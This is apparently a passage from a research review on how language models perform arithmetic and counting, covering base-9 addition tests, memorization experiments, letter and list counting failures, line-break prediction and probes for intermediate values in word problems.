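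It would also need a model with public training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one and lists the contents of the 100 billion tokens used in the middle stage of the model's training. Two synthetic maths datasets, both called TinyMATH, make up 1.1 percent of that mix. They complicate a simple count of how often a number appears, because a 24 in a worked calculation gives a model more practice at arithmetic than a 24 in a date. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) applies frequency counts to the earlier OLMo 2, but it studies the model's factual knowledge rather than its arithmetic.

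Researchers can also choose which sums a model practises. Barman and colleagues fine-tuned six models, from GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter Lucie, on 50,000 sums each. They therefore knew which sums the models had practised during fine-tuning, but the unpractised sums were also longer, and so harder.

### Working out 27 + 62 in base 9

Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and the second column from the right counts nines instead of tens. So 27 means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, and 62 means 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. Their sum is 81, or 9 × 9, which is written as 100 in base 9.

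Column addition gives the same result without any conversion. In the ones column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so we do the same. A model that ignored the base would answer 89, which isn't a valid number in base 9.

Column addition works the same way in every base, except for the point at which a column carries. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, therefore expected a model with a general method to do about equally well in every base. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM-2 and an early Claude on 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases. Outside base 10, they used only problems whose answer differs from the base-10 answer.

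A model might fail simply because it overlooked the instruction about the base. As a control, the researchers asked for the number that follows a given one. In base 9, 28 is followed by 30. GPT-4's results, in percent, were:

| Base | Sums, no written steps | Sums, written steps | Sums, written steps and 16 examples | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
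| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

Half of the control's 200 items ask what follows a number ending in 0, and the answer is the same in every base, so a model that always counted in base 10 would still score 50 percent in base 9. Claude scored 47.5 percent and PaLM-2 scored 53.5 percent, so they may have failed nearly all the sums only because they ignored the base. GPT-4's 90 percent is more convincing evidence that it can count in base 9, because it must have answered at least 80 of the other 100 items correctly.

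The choice of problems also made the unfamiliar bases slightly harder. The base-9 problems were chosen so that their answers differ from the base-10 answers, which happens only when at least one column carries. About a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 have no carry. This difference can't explain GPT-4's gap, though, because without written steps it got every base-10 sum right, including those with carries.

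### What a failure in base 9 shows

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on procedures that don't transfer from base 10, which is well supported for the models they tested. This doesn't imply that the models memorized their sums, because a model could compute its answers with a procedure that works only in base 10.

The routes described so far are specific to base 10. A feature for "ends in 7 plus ends in 2" that leads to "the sum ends in 9" is wrong in base 9. The circles that Llama 3.1 8B uses for addition don't help either, because the last digit in base 9 depends on the remainder after division by 9, and none of the circles has a period of 9. To add 27 and 62 in base 9, the model would have to convert them to 25 and 56 in base 10, add those, and convert 81 back to base 9, all in one forward pass. It does something similar for months, but its training data contains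 far more questions about months than sums in base 9.

Lack of practice probably explains much of the gap. Base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 8 is, yet GPT-4 did much better in base 8, which Wu and colleagues attribute to bases 8 and 16 being more common in text. The gains from examples also suggest a lack of practice. One worked example raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 from 60.2 to 97.3 percent, and 16 examples more than doubled its accuracy in base 9. Sixteen two-digit sums have only 32 columns, too few to cover all 45 pairs of base-9 digits, so GPT-4 must already have known much of what it needed, and the examples helped it apply that knowledge.

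Wu and colleagues argue that practice alone doesn't explain the gap between base 10 and base 9. They say a learner who understands addition should be able to apply it in an unfamiliar base, and they expect that people could, given enough time. They also note that the gap remained after 16 examples, with the gains levelling off. These are good reasons to doubt that GPT-4 had a fully general skill, but they don't show how it added in base 10.

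*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replaced 0.09 percent of the training data of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with word problems in arithmetic modulo 23, where numbers wrap around after 22. The new model solved easy problems almost perfectly, and 40 percent of those that took five or six steps. The standard model's accuracy fell quickly as the problems got harder. So poor results in an unusual number system can come from a lack of training examples, even when the model is large enough to learn it. But there are only 529 pairs of numbers to add modulo 23, so the model could have memorized the individual sums and learned a general way of combining them.

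### Reasoning models and other bases

GPT-4's results come from a version released in March 2023. Some recent models can multiply two four-digit numbers without written steps, so it would be surprising if they still got most two-digit sums in base 9 wrong. Researchers still use number bases as a test. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes problems in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, such as 14 + 57 = 73 in base 8. However, Wu and colleagues published their problems and code, so newer models may have been trained on them, which would make the test less reliable.

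Models that write long solutions can also avoid adding in the unfamiliar base by converting to base 10. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints a response to 66 + 50 in base 7, asked with Wu and colleagues' prompt. The response converts the numbers to 48 and 35, adds them to get 83, and converts that back to 146. It also gets 146 by adding the columns in base 7. The conversion needs only ordinary addition and knowledge of what a base is, so a correct answer with written steps doesn't show that a model's addition works in every base.

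*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive recent comparison. It tested eight reasoning models on addition and multiplication in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of one to ten digits. There were 50 problems for each combination, and each model tried every problem 32 times.

The repeated attempts matter because results with similar first-attempt accuracy can differ greatly in the share of problems solved at least once. Wu and colleagues took only one answer to each problem, so their results can't distinguish a model with no method from one that applies its method unreliably. A lucky guess is practically impossible with ten-digit numbers in base 7, so even one correct answer in 32 is evidence of some method, though the method may be conversion to base 10.

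The eight models are all open models released by 2025, and the largest has 120 billion parameters. Their results can't establish how large the gap is in the strongest models of 2026, and neither can the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-J. No base-9 gap or frequency gap has been established for those 2026 models.

### Removing rarely used weights

A more direct way to test for memorization is to remove the parts of a model that store memorized text and see whether its arithmetic suffers. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this on OLMo 2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They used the curvature of the loss to look for these parts in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and its curvature in a given direction is how sharply it rises when the weights move that way.

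The researchers estimated the average curvature over about 20 million tokens of text. A direction that many texts depend on has high average curvature. A direction that matters only for one memorized passage makes little difference to the rest, so its average is low. They split each weight matrix W into components:

W = the sum of Cᵢⱼ · uᵢ · vⱼᵀ over all i and j

Here vⱼ is a pattern in the matrix's input, uᵢ is a pattern in its output, and Cᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between them. The curvature of a component is approximately λᵢ · μⱼ, where λᵢ measures how sensitive the loss is to uᵢ, and μⱼ measures how strongly vⱼ is present in typical inputs. In the MLPs of layers 23 to 25, the researchers kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60 percent of the total curvature, and removed the rest.

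The edit cut the share of a set of memorized training passages that the model could recite from 99.9 percent to 3.4 percent. After the edit, it could recite 16.1 percent of a set of historical quotations. It kept 95 to 106 percent of its original accuracy on logical reasoning, but only 74 to 86 percent on factual questions without a source text and 66 to 74 percent on maths, which included two-digit addition and subtraction without written steps.

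By a very rough calculation, arithmetic is at least as fragile as recitation, though at first it seems much sturdier. A quotation counted as memorized only if the model got all of its last eight tokens right. If the edit affected each token independently, 16.1 percent for eight tokens would mean about 80 percent for one.

However, arithmetic can be fragile without being memorized. The method selects weights that matter little for ordinary text. Since most ordinary text contains no sums, a mechanism that computed sums exactly and did nothing else could also have low average curvature. Merullo and colleagues say that the sums themselves may be memorized, or that precise calculation may need weights with few other uses. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does suggest that arithmetic depends on more specialized parts of the model than logical reasoning does.

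### Which documents affect a worked answer

If a model recalls its arithmetic, the documents that contain the answers should have a strong effect on its output. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such documents in the training data of two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They took a sample of 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens. Retraining the models without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so they estimated its effect as

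influence = (gradient for the answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (gradient for the document)

A gradient here is the direction in which a small change to the weights most increases the probability of a text. H describes the curvature of the loss. The influence is large and positive if learning the document makes the answer much more likely.

Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 maths questions, writing out its steps for the maths. The smaller model, for example, solved "(7 - 4) * 7" by writing that 7 - 4 = 3 and then that 3 * 7 = 21. For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. They found it for 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one. For the maths questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger.

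The sample did contain answers to some individual steps. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a partial search found documents that contained the result of a step but weren't among the 500 most influential. Documents influential for one maths question also tended to be influential for others of the same type, and many of them showed how to do a similar calculation with different numbers. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from these documents and were not retrieving answers.

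The researchers concede that their sample could have missed rare documents that matter most for maths, which might support the opposite conclusion, but they consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. It is harder to rule out that the model memorized common results. A result like 3 × 7 = 21 occurs in so many documents that a model could memorize it without any one of them having much influence.

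The influence scores also cover the whole written solution, in which the 3 and the 21 are only a few of the tokens. The finding may therefore reflect how the models set out the steps more than how they get each result. If so, it is compatible with the fragile arithmetic in OLMo 2. In one example from Merullo and colleagues, the edited model answered a word problem about sheep with the same steps as the original but got the final sum wrong, writing 20 + 80 + 160 = 220 instead of 260.

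## Counting letters and list items

Language models are known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", even though the task requires only adding small numbers. In several studies from 2026, researchers could read the correct count from a model's activations even when the model gave a wrong answer. They disagree about what goes wrong between the activations and the answer, and the models may not have used that count at all. Unless noted otherwise, the models answered without writing out steps.

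The question combines four subtasks. Suppose a tokenizer splits the word into "straw" and "berry". The model receives two tokens and no letters, so it must have learned the spelling of each token in training. It then has to pick out the r's (one in "straw", two in "berry"), add them up and output "3". Other counting tasks leave out some of this:

| Task | Spelling | Picking out matches | Adding up | Stating the number |
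|---|---|---|---|---|
| The r's in "strawberry" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The items in a list of fruit | no | no | yes | yes |
| The apples in a list that also contains a banana | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The right place for a line break | word lengths only | no | yes | no |

A wrong answer about "strawberry" could come from any of the four subtasks, and the other tasks help to narrow it down.

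### Letters within a word

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33 percent, and the models' accuracy was close to that. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

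A lack of spelling information doesn't seem to be why models miscount letters. The researchers trained linear probes for each letter to read how often it occurs, and tested them on held-out words. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes were over 90 percent accurate for single tokens in the early layers, and over 80 percent accurate for whole words at the word's last token. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, their accuracy stayed below 80 percent.

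This is weaker evidence that the models had counted anything. A probe for p only has to handle p, whereas the model has to pick out whichever letter the prompt names. The probe may therefore succeed by reading the spelling of "apple", even if the model hasn't used that spelling to count.

Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to follow a gap in probability through the layers:

Δ = P(the model's answer) − P(the correct answer)

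In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap grew by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last layer's MLP, 9 in the last layer's attention heads and 8 in the last layer's MLP. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last MLP added about 7.5 points and the other late components added almost nothing. The researchers conclude that the last layers suppress a correct answer.

But they measured this only on prompts the model got wrong, where the gap has to end up positive. A model that never had the right answer and settled on a guess in its last layers would show the same growth. Their patching experiments give the account only limited support. One late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B made the correct answer less likely when they copied in its activity from a prompt with that answer, but no head stood out as carrying letter information to the end of the prompt.

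### Ten apples

Counting the words in a list that repeats one word doesn't require a model to know the word's spelling, and requires almost no selection of which items to count. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Each "apple" was a single token. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. Qwen2.5-3B and 7B answered correctly, but all five models failed when "banana" replaced one of the middle apples. Qwen2.5-3B still answered 10, so it may have been giving the length of the list.

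In Llama 3.2 1B, linear probes recover the number of apples with an R² above 0.99 from the first layer on. (R² is the share of the variation in the true count that the probe's predictions account for.) Venkatesh traces the wrong answer to the MLP in layer 14 of 16. For every list length tested from 8 to 15, the logit lens showed 12 as the leading number before this MLP and 8 after it. Venkatesh concludes that the MLP overwrites the correct count with a fixed wrong answer.

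The evidence for a fixed answer is strong, but the claim that the MLP overwrites a correct answer is not well supported, at least in this model. Just before the MLP, the leading number was 12 whether the list had 8 apples or 15, so there was no correct answer to overwrite in either case. Removing the MLP left the answer at 8 for lists of 9 to 11 apples and changed it to 16 for longer lists.

The account fits Llama 3.2 3B better. Venkatesh replaced the output of a late MLP with its average over lists of ten different words. The model then counted eight, nine and eleven apples correctly, and for ten apples it answered 11 instead of 14. Putting commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the ten apples also made the model answer 10, which is correct. Most of these internal measurements used one prompt per condition.

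Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, proposes that the model has the count but doesn't put it in a form that the output matrix can turn into a digit. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B and questions such as how many cats appear in a passage that also mentions other animals. Each token in the vocabulary has a row in the output matrix, and the token's score depends on how well the final vector lines up with that row. Garcia compared the direction w in which a probe finds the count with the row e for each number:

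cos(w, e) = (w · e) / (|w| · |e|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 or −1 if they lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. Its average absolute value was 0.016, about the same as for random directions.

Garcia then retrained only the output matrix's rows for the digits 1 to 9. This raised accuracy from 13.7 to 60.7 percent when the model could choose only among those digits. When it could output any token, accuracy was 0 percent. Adjusting the attention layers instead gave 83.1 percent accuracy without restricting the output. Much of the problem must therefore lie before the output matrix, as Garcia acknowledges.

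Stating the number is also difficult in itself. The unmodified Qwen3-8B scored from 0.1 to 38.8 percent on counting animals, depending on how Garcia laid out the prompt and how many tokens the model could write.

If the last layers suppressed correct answers, the logit lens should find many more of them in the middle of the network than at the end. In Qwen3-8B, it found the correct number for 41.6 percent of prompts in layer 26, the highest share in any layer, and for 38.6 percent in the last layer. That small drop favours Garcia's account, that the model fails to convert the count. The apple lists favour overwriting in Llama 3.2 3B, so each account may be right about a different model.

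### One list, several kinds of error

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, compared models directly, by giving seven of them the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. Some lists consisted of common words and others of rare words, foreign words or nonsense strings. Four of the models show how much the errors differ:

| Model | Correct, common words | Correct, nonsense strings | Typical wrong answer |
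|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 92% | a nearby even number |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | a nearby even number |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | one of a few mid-sized numbers |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | a number that is too low |

Qwen2.5-32B correctly counted the items in every list of ten common words but in only 5 percent of lists of eleven, for which it mostly answered 12. A count that only became less precise with list length would not produce this pattern.

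Splitting items into more tokens doesn't explain the errors either. The nonsense strings had about four times as many tokens per item as the common words, yet all seven models counted them better, by 7 to 24 percentage points. The strings were also more distinctive, which may have helped.

Errors that look alike can have different causes. Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied the output of a late MLP by −0.5, which reverses and halves it. This corrected 20 to 25 percent of the errors on odd lengths in two Qwen models. Gemma 2 27B also favours even numbers, but the same change corrected only 5.5 percent of such errors there. Even in Qwen2.5-32B, the change broke more answers than it fixed (182 versus 84).

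Models that count correctly may also do so in different ways. *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) reports two qualitatively different mechanisms in small networks trained to count how often each item occurs in a sequence.

### Whether the model uses the readable count

Even when the models in the list study answered wrongly, a probe at the answer position recovered the exact number of items 85 to 96 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Across the studies, a readable count and a wrong answer often occur together, but a readable count doesn't mean the model had counted.

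Venkatesh's probes could have detected the length of the prompt instead of the count. The prompts differed only in the number of words in the list, so the count also determined how many tokens came before the answer. In lists of common words, the count probably also tracks prompt length, though less strictly.

A high R² can also hide an imprecise count. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked models to count records scattered through a long text. At each record, they probed for the number of records so far. In Qwen3-8B, R² was 0.91, which sounds precise. But for counts spread evenly from 1 to 10, the variance is 8.25, and the typical error would be

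√(0.09 × 8.25) ≈ 0.86

If errors of that size follow a normal distribution, rounding gives the right count only about 44 percent of the time. Shan and colleagues also assigned each activation to the count with the closest average activation, and only 46 percent of these assignments were right. Ait Hou and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how often the rounded prediction was exactly right.

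Shan and colleagues also tried to change the encoded count in ten prompts per model, each containing three records that the model had counted correctly. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not reliably raise or lower the answer. The models evidently did not use that direction to produce the answer, although they may have encoded the count elsewhere too.

### Line breaks: a count the model does use

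In a different task, changing the encoded count does change the model's behavior. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model usually predicted the breaks correctly.

In one example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", takes up 10 with its space and full stop. Since 42 + 10 is more than 50, the model starts a new line. To do this, it needs the number of characters already on the line, the width of the earlier lines and the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

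The character count starts as a rough estimate. Attention heads in the first layer in effect multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by the average token length, about four characters, and then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Heads in the second layer refine the result. The model represents the count as a position on a curve in six dimensions, which partly resembles the helix other models use for numbers.

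Other attention heads compare this count with the width of the line. Each head in effect rotates the curve so that a given count lines up with a slightly larger width, so it responds most strongly when a certain number of characters is left. Together, several heads with different offsets give a fairly precise estimate of the remaining space. Later features combine this estimate with the length of the next word.

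To test whether the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activations in those six dimensions with the average for a different count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing the six dimensions greatly worsened its predictions only where the next token was a line break.

The count is approximate. Probes for it had a typical error of five characters, which would be far too large for answering "How many characters are in this line?" Placing a line break takes less precision because a small error matters only when the next word barely fits or barely doesn't. The model also never has to state the number, and it has trained on many examples of wrapped text. Even so, Gurnee and colleagues found character sequences that disrupt the counting heads, which they compare to visual illusions. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up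 with other models, reports that size alone doesn't determine how well a model places line breaks.

### Cities, chemicals and phone numbers

A procedure for counting list items should work equally well whatever the items are. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) tested this with lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers and emojis. The items were separated by vertical bars and never repeated. The gap in accuracy between each model's easiest and hardest types of item was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. o3 is a reasoning model, so its answers don't come from a single forward pass.

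The paper's headline figure of over 40 percent therefore describes only o3. The smaller gaps could be due to chance, because the best of six scores will be above the worst even if all six types are equally hard. The reported gaps are all multiples of 1/80, which suggests 80 lists per type. If so, and if the true accuracy is 50 percent, chance alone would produce a gap of about 14 points. The gap for o3 is far too large to be chance, and Claude's probably is too.

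o3 and Claude probably didn't simply fail to tell the items apart, because naming the separator in the prompt or putting tags around each item hardly changed their gaps. When Ríos-García and colleagues gave every type of list the same number of tokens, the gaps exceeded 25 points in all four models. This control is less convincing because lists of short items then had more items, which usually makes a list harder to count.

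Ait Hou and colleagues' results also support this, since all seven of their models counted nonsense strings better than the same number of common words. So a test that uses only lists of fruit doesn't show how well a model counts addresses. List length matters too, since Qwen2.5-32B would have had a perfect score on a test that used only lists of ten common words. A fair test of counting should use several kinds of items over the same range of list lengths and report the accuracy for each kind.

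### Writing the items out

When Ait Hou and colleagues told models to write out the items before giving the number, Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B got 97 to 100 percent right on both odd and even lengths. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model that did not get this instruction, still did much worse on odd lengths.

Shan and colleagues tested how written reasoning steps affect accuracy by comparing twelve pairs of models or settings with reasoning on and off. Without reasoning, median accuracy in texts of 1,000 tokens fell from 100 percent for three records to 30 percent for ten and 0 percent for twenty. Reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over all text lengths and record counts tested.

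According to a summary by Ríos-García and colleagues, Yehudai and colleagues showed in 2024 that a transformer can count how often a token occurs if the size of its vectors grows in proportion to the length of the text, and that it fails below a certain size. Qwen3-8B's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so this limit is unlikely to explain why the model miscounts a dozen cats, or twenty records in 1,000 tokens, when it answers without reasoning. The limit could matter more in much longer texts.

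Without reasoning, certain heads in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B attend to all the records at once, just before the answer. With reasoning, the model lists the records one by one, and certain heads attend mainly to the record it is about to write. The running count is also much clearer with reasoning. On the same Qwen3-8B inputs, the nearest-average method identified the count correctly for 98 percent of the items the model wrote, but for only 46 percent of the records in the text when reasoning was off.

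The final answer depends on the written list. Shan and colleagues let each model finish its list, then erased its internal representations of the records in the original text. Accuracy stayed at 97 percent for Qwen and 70 percent for Gemma. When they instead erased the representations of the list, accuracy fell to 1 percent for Qwen and 15 percent for Gemma.

The researchers also looked for an internal counter of progress through the list. They used lists without item numbers and copied the activity at the end of one item back to the end of the item before it. In 24 of 30 trials with Qwen and 21 of 30 with Gemma, the model then skipped a record, as if it had already written it. This shows that the copied activity determines where the model continues, but not that it contains a number. Shan and colleagues note that the activity also contains information about the record itself, and knowing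 which record came last is enough to continue a list.

Reasoning doesn't make counting fully reliable, because the model can miss a record at any step. If each step fails independently with probability γ, the chance of counting N records correctly is

(1 − γ)ᴺ

With an independent failure rate of 1 percent per record, the chance of no failures is 95 percent for five records and 82 percent for twenty. Failures become more common in longer texts. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 E4B always counted five records correctly in texts of 1,000 tokens, but only 43 percent of the time in texts of 20,000 tokens.

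## A word problem solved without written steps

Tom has 47 marbles. He buys 25 more and then gives 38 to Ann. How many does he have left? Most people would add 47 and 25 to get 72, then subtract 38 to get 34. A model that outputs only "34" may or may not have computed the 72. It could have subtracted 38 from 47 to get 9, then added 25. It could also have combined all three numbers at once, estimating that the answer is in the thirties and getting the last digit from 7 + 5 − 8 = 4. A value like 72, which a model may compute without writing it, is a latent intermediate quantity.

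### What a model knows before it writes

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2-style model on synthetic word problems with written solutions. The model solved 99 percent of new problems of the same kind and did well on problems that needed more operations than any in training. Even the easier of the two datasets allows at least 7 billion solution patterns, far too many for a model of this size to memorize.

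The model's solutions rarely contained an unnecessary step. If a problem gives X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the goal is to find Y, the model computes X and Y and leaves out E, which requires identifying what Y depends on. Ye and colleagues trained probes on the last layer to predict whether the solution needs a given quantity. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, these probes were right 95 to 99.8 percent of the time.

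The probes also help explain the model's mistakes. In a harder test, the model sometimes computed unnecessary quantities. The probes correctly labelled only 17 to 49 percent of these as unnecessary, compared with an accuracy of 90 to 96 percent across all quantities in the test. The model had apparently misclassified these quantities as necessary before it started to write.

But a model can represent that a quantity is needed without having computed its value. Another probe read values after each written sentence, but the correct label for any quantity the solution hadn't reached yet was "not yet computed", so the probe couldn't reveal a value that the model had computed early. In the marble problem, a model like this one would represent from the start that Tom's total is needed, but might not compute the 72 until it wrote it.

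### Middle steps that a probe hardly finds

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, tested whether a model's hidden states contain the value from each step of a problem when the model writes no steps. A typical prompt gave E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B − 1 and told the model to state A directly. Yu trained a linear probe for each value at the last token of the prompt. In the later layers of Qwen2.5-72B, the probes found the first value and the final answer, but when there were two or more values in between, they found hardly any of those. The model still got 83 percent of four-step problems and 65 percent of five-step problems right. Yu suspects that it guessed the answers from experience.

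A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave the opposite result, with its intermediate values appearing one after another, each in later layers than the last. Its developers had trained it on written steps that they gradually removed, the same method that taught a small transformer to multiply. But the model solved only 78 percent of three-step problems and 5 percent of five-step problems, apparently because it ran out of layers.

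Yu's result for Qwen shows only that the middle values were hard to find at the last token. The model could have computed D at the end of D's equation and kept it there.

### Reading a sum from two copied numbers

A successful probe can mislead as well. Suppose the activations contain separate copies of 47 and 25, and the model has never added them. A probe that chooses among possible sums could give each candidate s the score

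score(s) = 2s · 47 + 2s · 25 − s²

This is a legitimate linear probe, because each term depends on one number at most. The scores for 71, 72 and 73 are 5,183, 5,184 and 5,183, and 72 has the highest score of all. The probe would find the correct sum every time, for any two numbers, although only the probe had added them. (A single neuron can't do this, as the argument about lookup features showed, but the probe compares many scores.)

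*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) shows that copies of this kind are present. The study is a preprint by an independent researcher, who registered most of the experiments in advance. Shalev Merin made ten versions of each word problem that differed only in the last digit of one number, so any difference between their activations at the last token must come from that digit. Once the average over the ten versions was subtracted, a probe identified the digit 79 to 88 percent of the time on average in three models, and more often in a fourth. It did as well with a number in an irrelevant sentence about park benches, and even with a colour word.

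An ordinary probe, which works from one prompt at a time, identified the same digit only 12 to 27 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Even with 45,000 training questions, it reached at most 52 percent. So a failed probe is weak evidence that a value is absent, at least when the wording varies between questions. Yu's prompts all had the same form, and ordinary probes identified copied numbers almost perfectly on prompts like that.

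### Copied, mixed or computed

Shalev Merin's tests compare matched problems that differ in one respect, such as whether Tom buys 25 marbles or loses them. They distinguish three states of the activations:

| | What the activations contain | What a probe can read |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | 47 and 25 separately | no more than it could from the two numbers alone |
| Mixed | some general combination of 47 and 25 | more than that, but sum and difference alike |
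| Computed | 72 if Tom buys, 22 if he loses | mainly the result of the operation in the problem |

To separate the last two, Shalev Merin removes the part of the activations that the copies explain and measures how much of the remaining variation the sum and the difference each account for. The score is

I = ½ · [(sum − difference) in addition problems + (difference − sum) in subtraction problems]

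It is close to zero for a general mixture and clearly positive for a computed value. Shalev Merin requires it to be at least 30 percent of the average share explained by the correct result. None of 840 simulated mixtures reached that level.

The study applied this to problems like the one about marbles in Ouro-1.4B, a small model that runs the same layers up to four times for each token. Just before the model wrote the last digit of its answer, the sum explained 0.006 of the remaining variation in addition problems and the difference explained 0.004. In subtraction problems, the difference explained 0.008 and the sum 0.001. The resulting score is 0.0045, more than 60 percent of the correct result's average share, so the value follows the operation.

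This doesn't establish that the model computed the intermediate quantity first. The model may already have the answer by then, and adding the 38 from the question to that answer, 34, gives the intermediate 72 again. Shalev Merin also replaced the part of the activations that encodes the intermediate value with the corresponding part from a matched problem. In about 4 percent of pairs, the written digit changed as it would if the model were using that value, compared with 0.3 percent for a random replacement. The test was inconclusive when the replacement was made before the model began writing the answer.

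### Whether a direct answer carries the sub-answer

The same study re-examined a claim by Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They concluded that models have not derived the answer when they finish reading a problem, and that models compute the sub-answers and the answer while writing the steps. Their problems have the form a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3, where the sub-answer b is 5 and the answer a is 6.

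Shalev Merin reproduced Kudo and colleagues' probe results in Qwen2.5-7B with somewhat higher accuracy. Before the model wrote any steps, the probe recovered the sub-answer 64 percent of the time (50.5 percent in Kudo and colleagues' work) and the answer 32 percent (17.9 percent). The model mostly took the copied digit 3 from the end of b's equation, not the sum 5, although the probe results could suggest that it finds b early. Replacing the activations there with those from a matched problem made the model write the other problem's b in 96 percent of pairs. Replacing only the copied digit had the same effect in 96 percent of pairs, while replacing what encodes b apart from the copies had it in 2 percent. These figures are for a short format in which the model writes b and then a.

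To test answers given without written steps, Shalev Merin used pairs of problems with the same answer but different sub-answers. For example, the problem above could be paired with a = 2 + b, b = 1 + 3, which also gives 6. If the model carries the value of b separately towards its answer, copying the activations that hold it from the second run into the first should make the model compute 1 + 4 = 5, which is the answer to neither problem. Shalev Merin replaced all the activations at the five tokens between b's equation and the answer, in every layer. The predicted answer appeared in only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of pairs. Replacing the activations at the token of the changed digit produced it in 88 to 90 percent.

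This is strong evidence that the model does not carry the sub-answer on its own through those tokens. The test cannot show whether the model carries a finished answer through them, because both problems in each pair have the same final answer. In a second test, where the final answers differed, the same replacement produced the other problem's answer in about 8 percent of pairs, mostly because of the equals sign just before the answer. Shalev Merin treats this result as unclear.

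The digits in the question affected the answer through layer 23 of 28, so the model seems to put the answer together late. It may add 2 and 3 and then 1 in the last few layers, or it may have memorized the answers for such small combinations of digits. The tests don't distinguish between these explanations, and they cover only one model and single-digit numbers. They also show that the ordinary probe was misleading about position. It recovered the sub-answer up to 58 percent of the time at the last token of the question, but the final answer didn't depend on anything at that token.

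### Chaining the numbers

A model can also solve many of these problems with a shortcut that skips the intermediate quantities. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on chains of up to five additions and subtractions, without written steps. When the training equations always followed the order of the calculation, the model solved every five-step problem, 99 percent of six-step problems and nearly 90 percent of seven-step ones.

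This model appears to compute the intermediate values. Activation patching showed each result forming at the end of its equation and passing to the next equation in later layers. When the researchers limited each token's attention to the length of one equation, the model failed completely. Its accuracy recovered quickly when they extended that range to the previous equation.

A second model, trained on the same problems with the equations in random order, solved only about 40 percent of five-step problems. Putting the test equations in the order of the calculation hardly helped, so the low accuracy was due to the order in training rather than the order in the test. With the test equations in order, the model's accuracy on five-step problems fell from 92 percent when no variable was subtracted to 20 percent with one and 4 percent with two.

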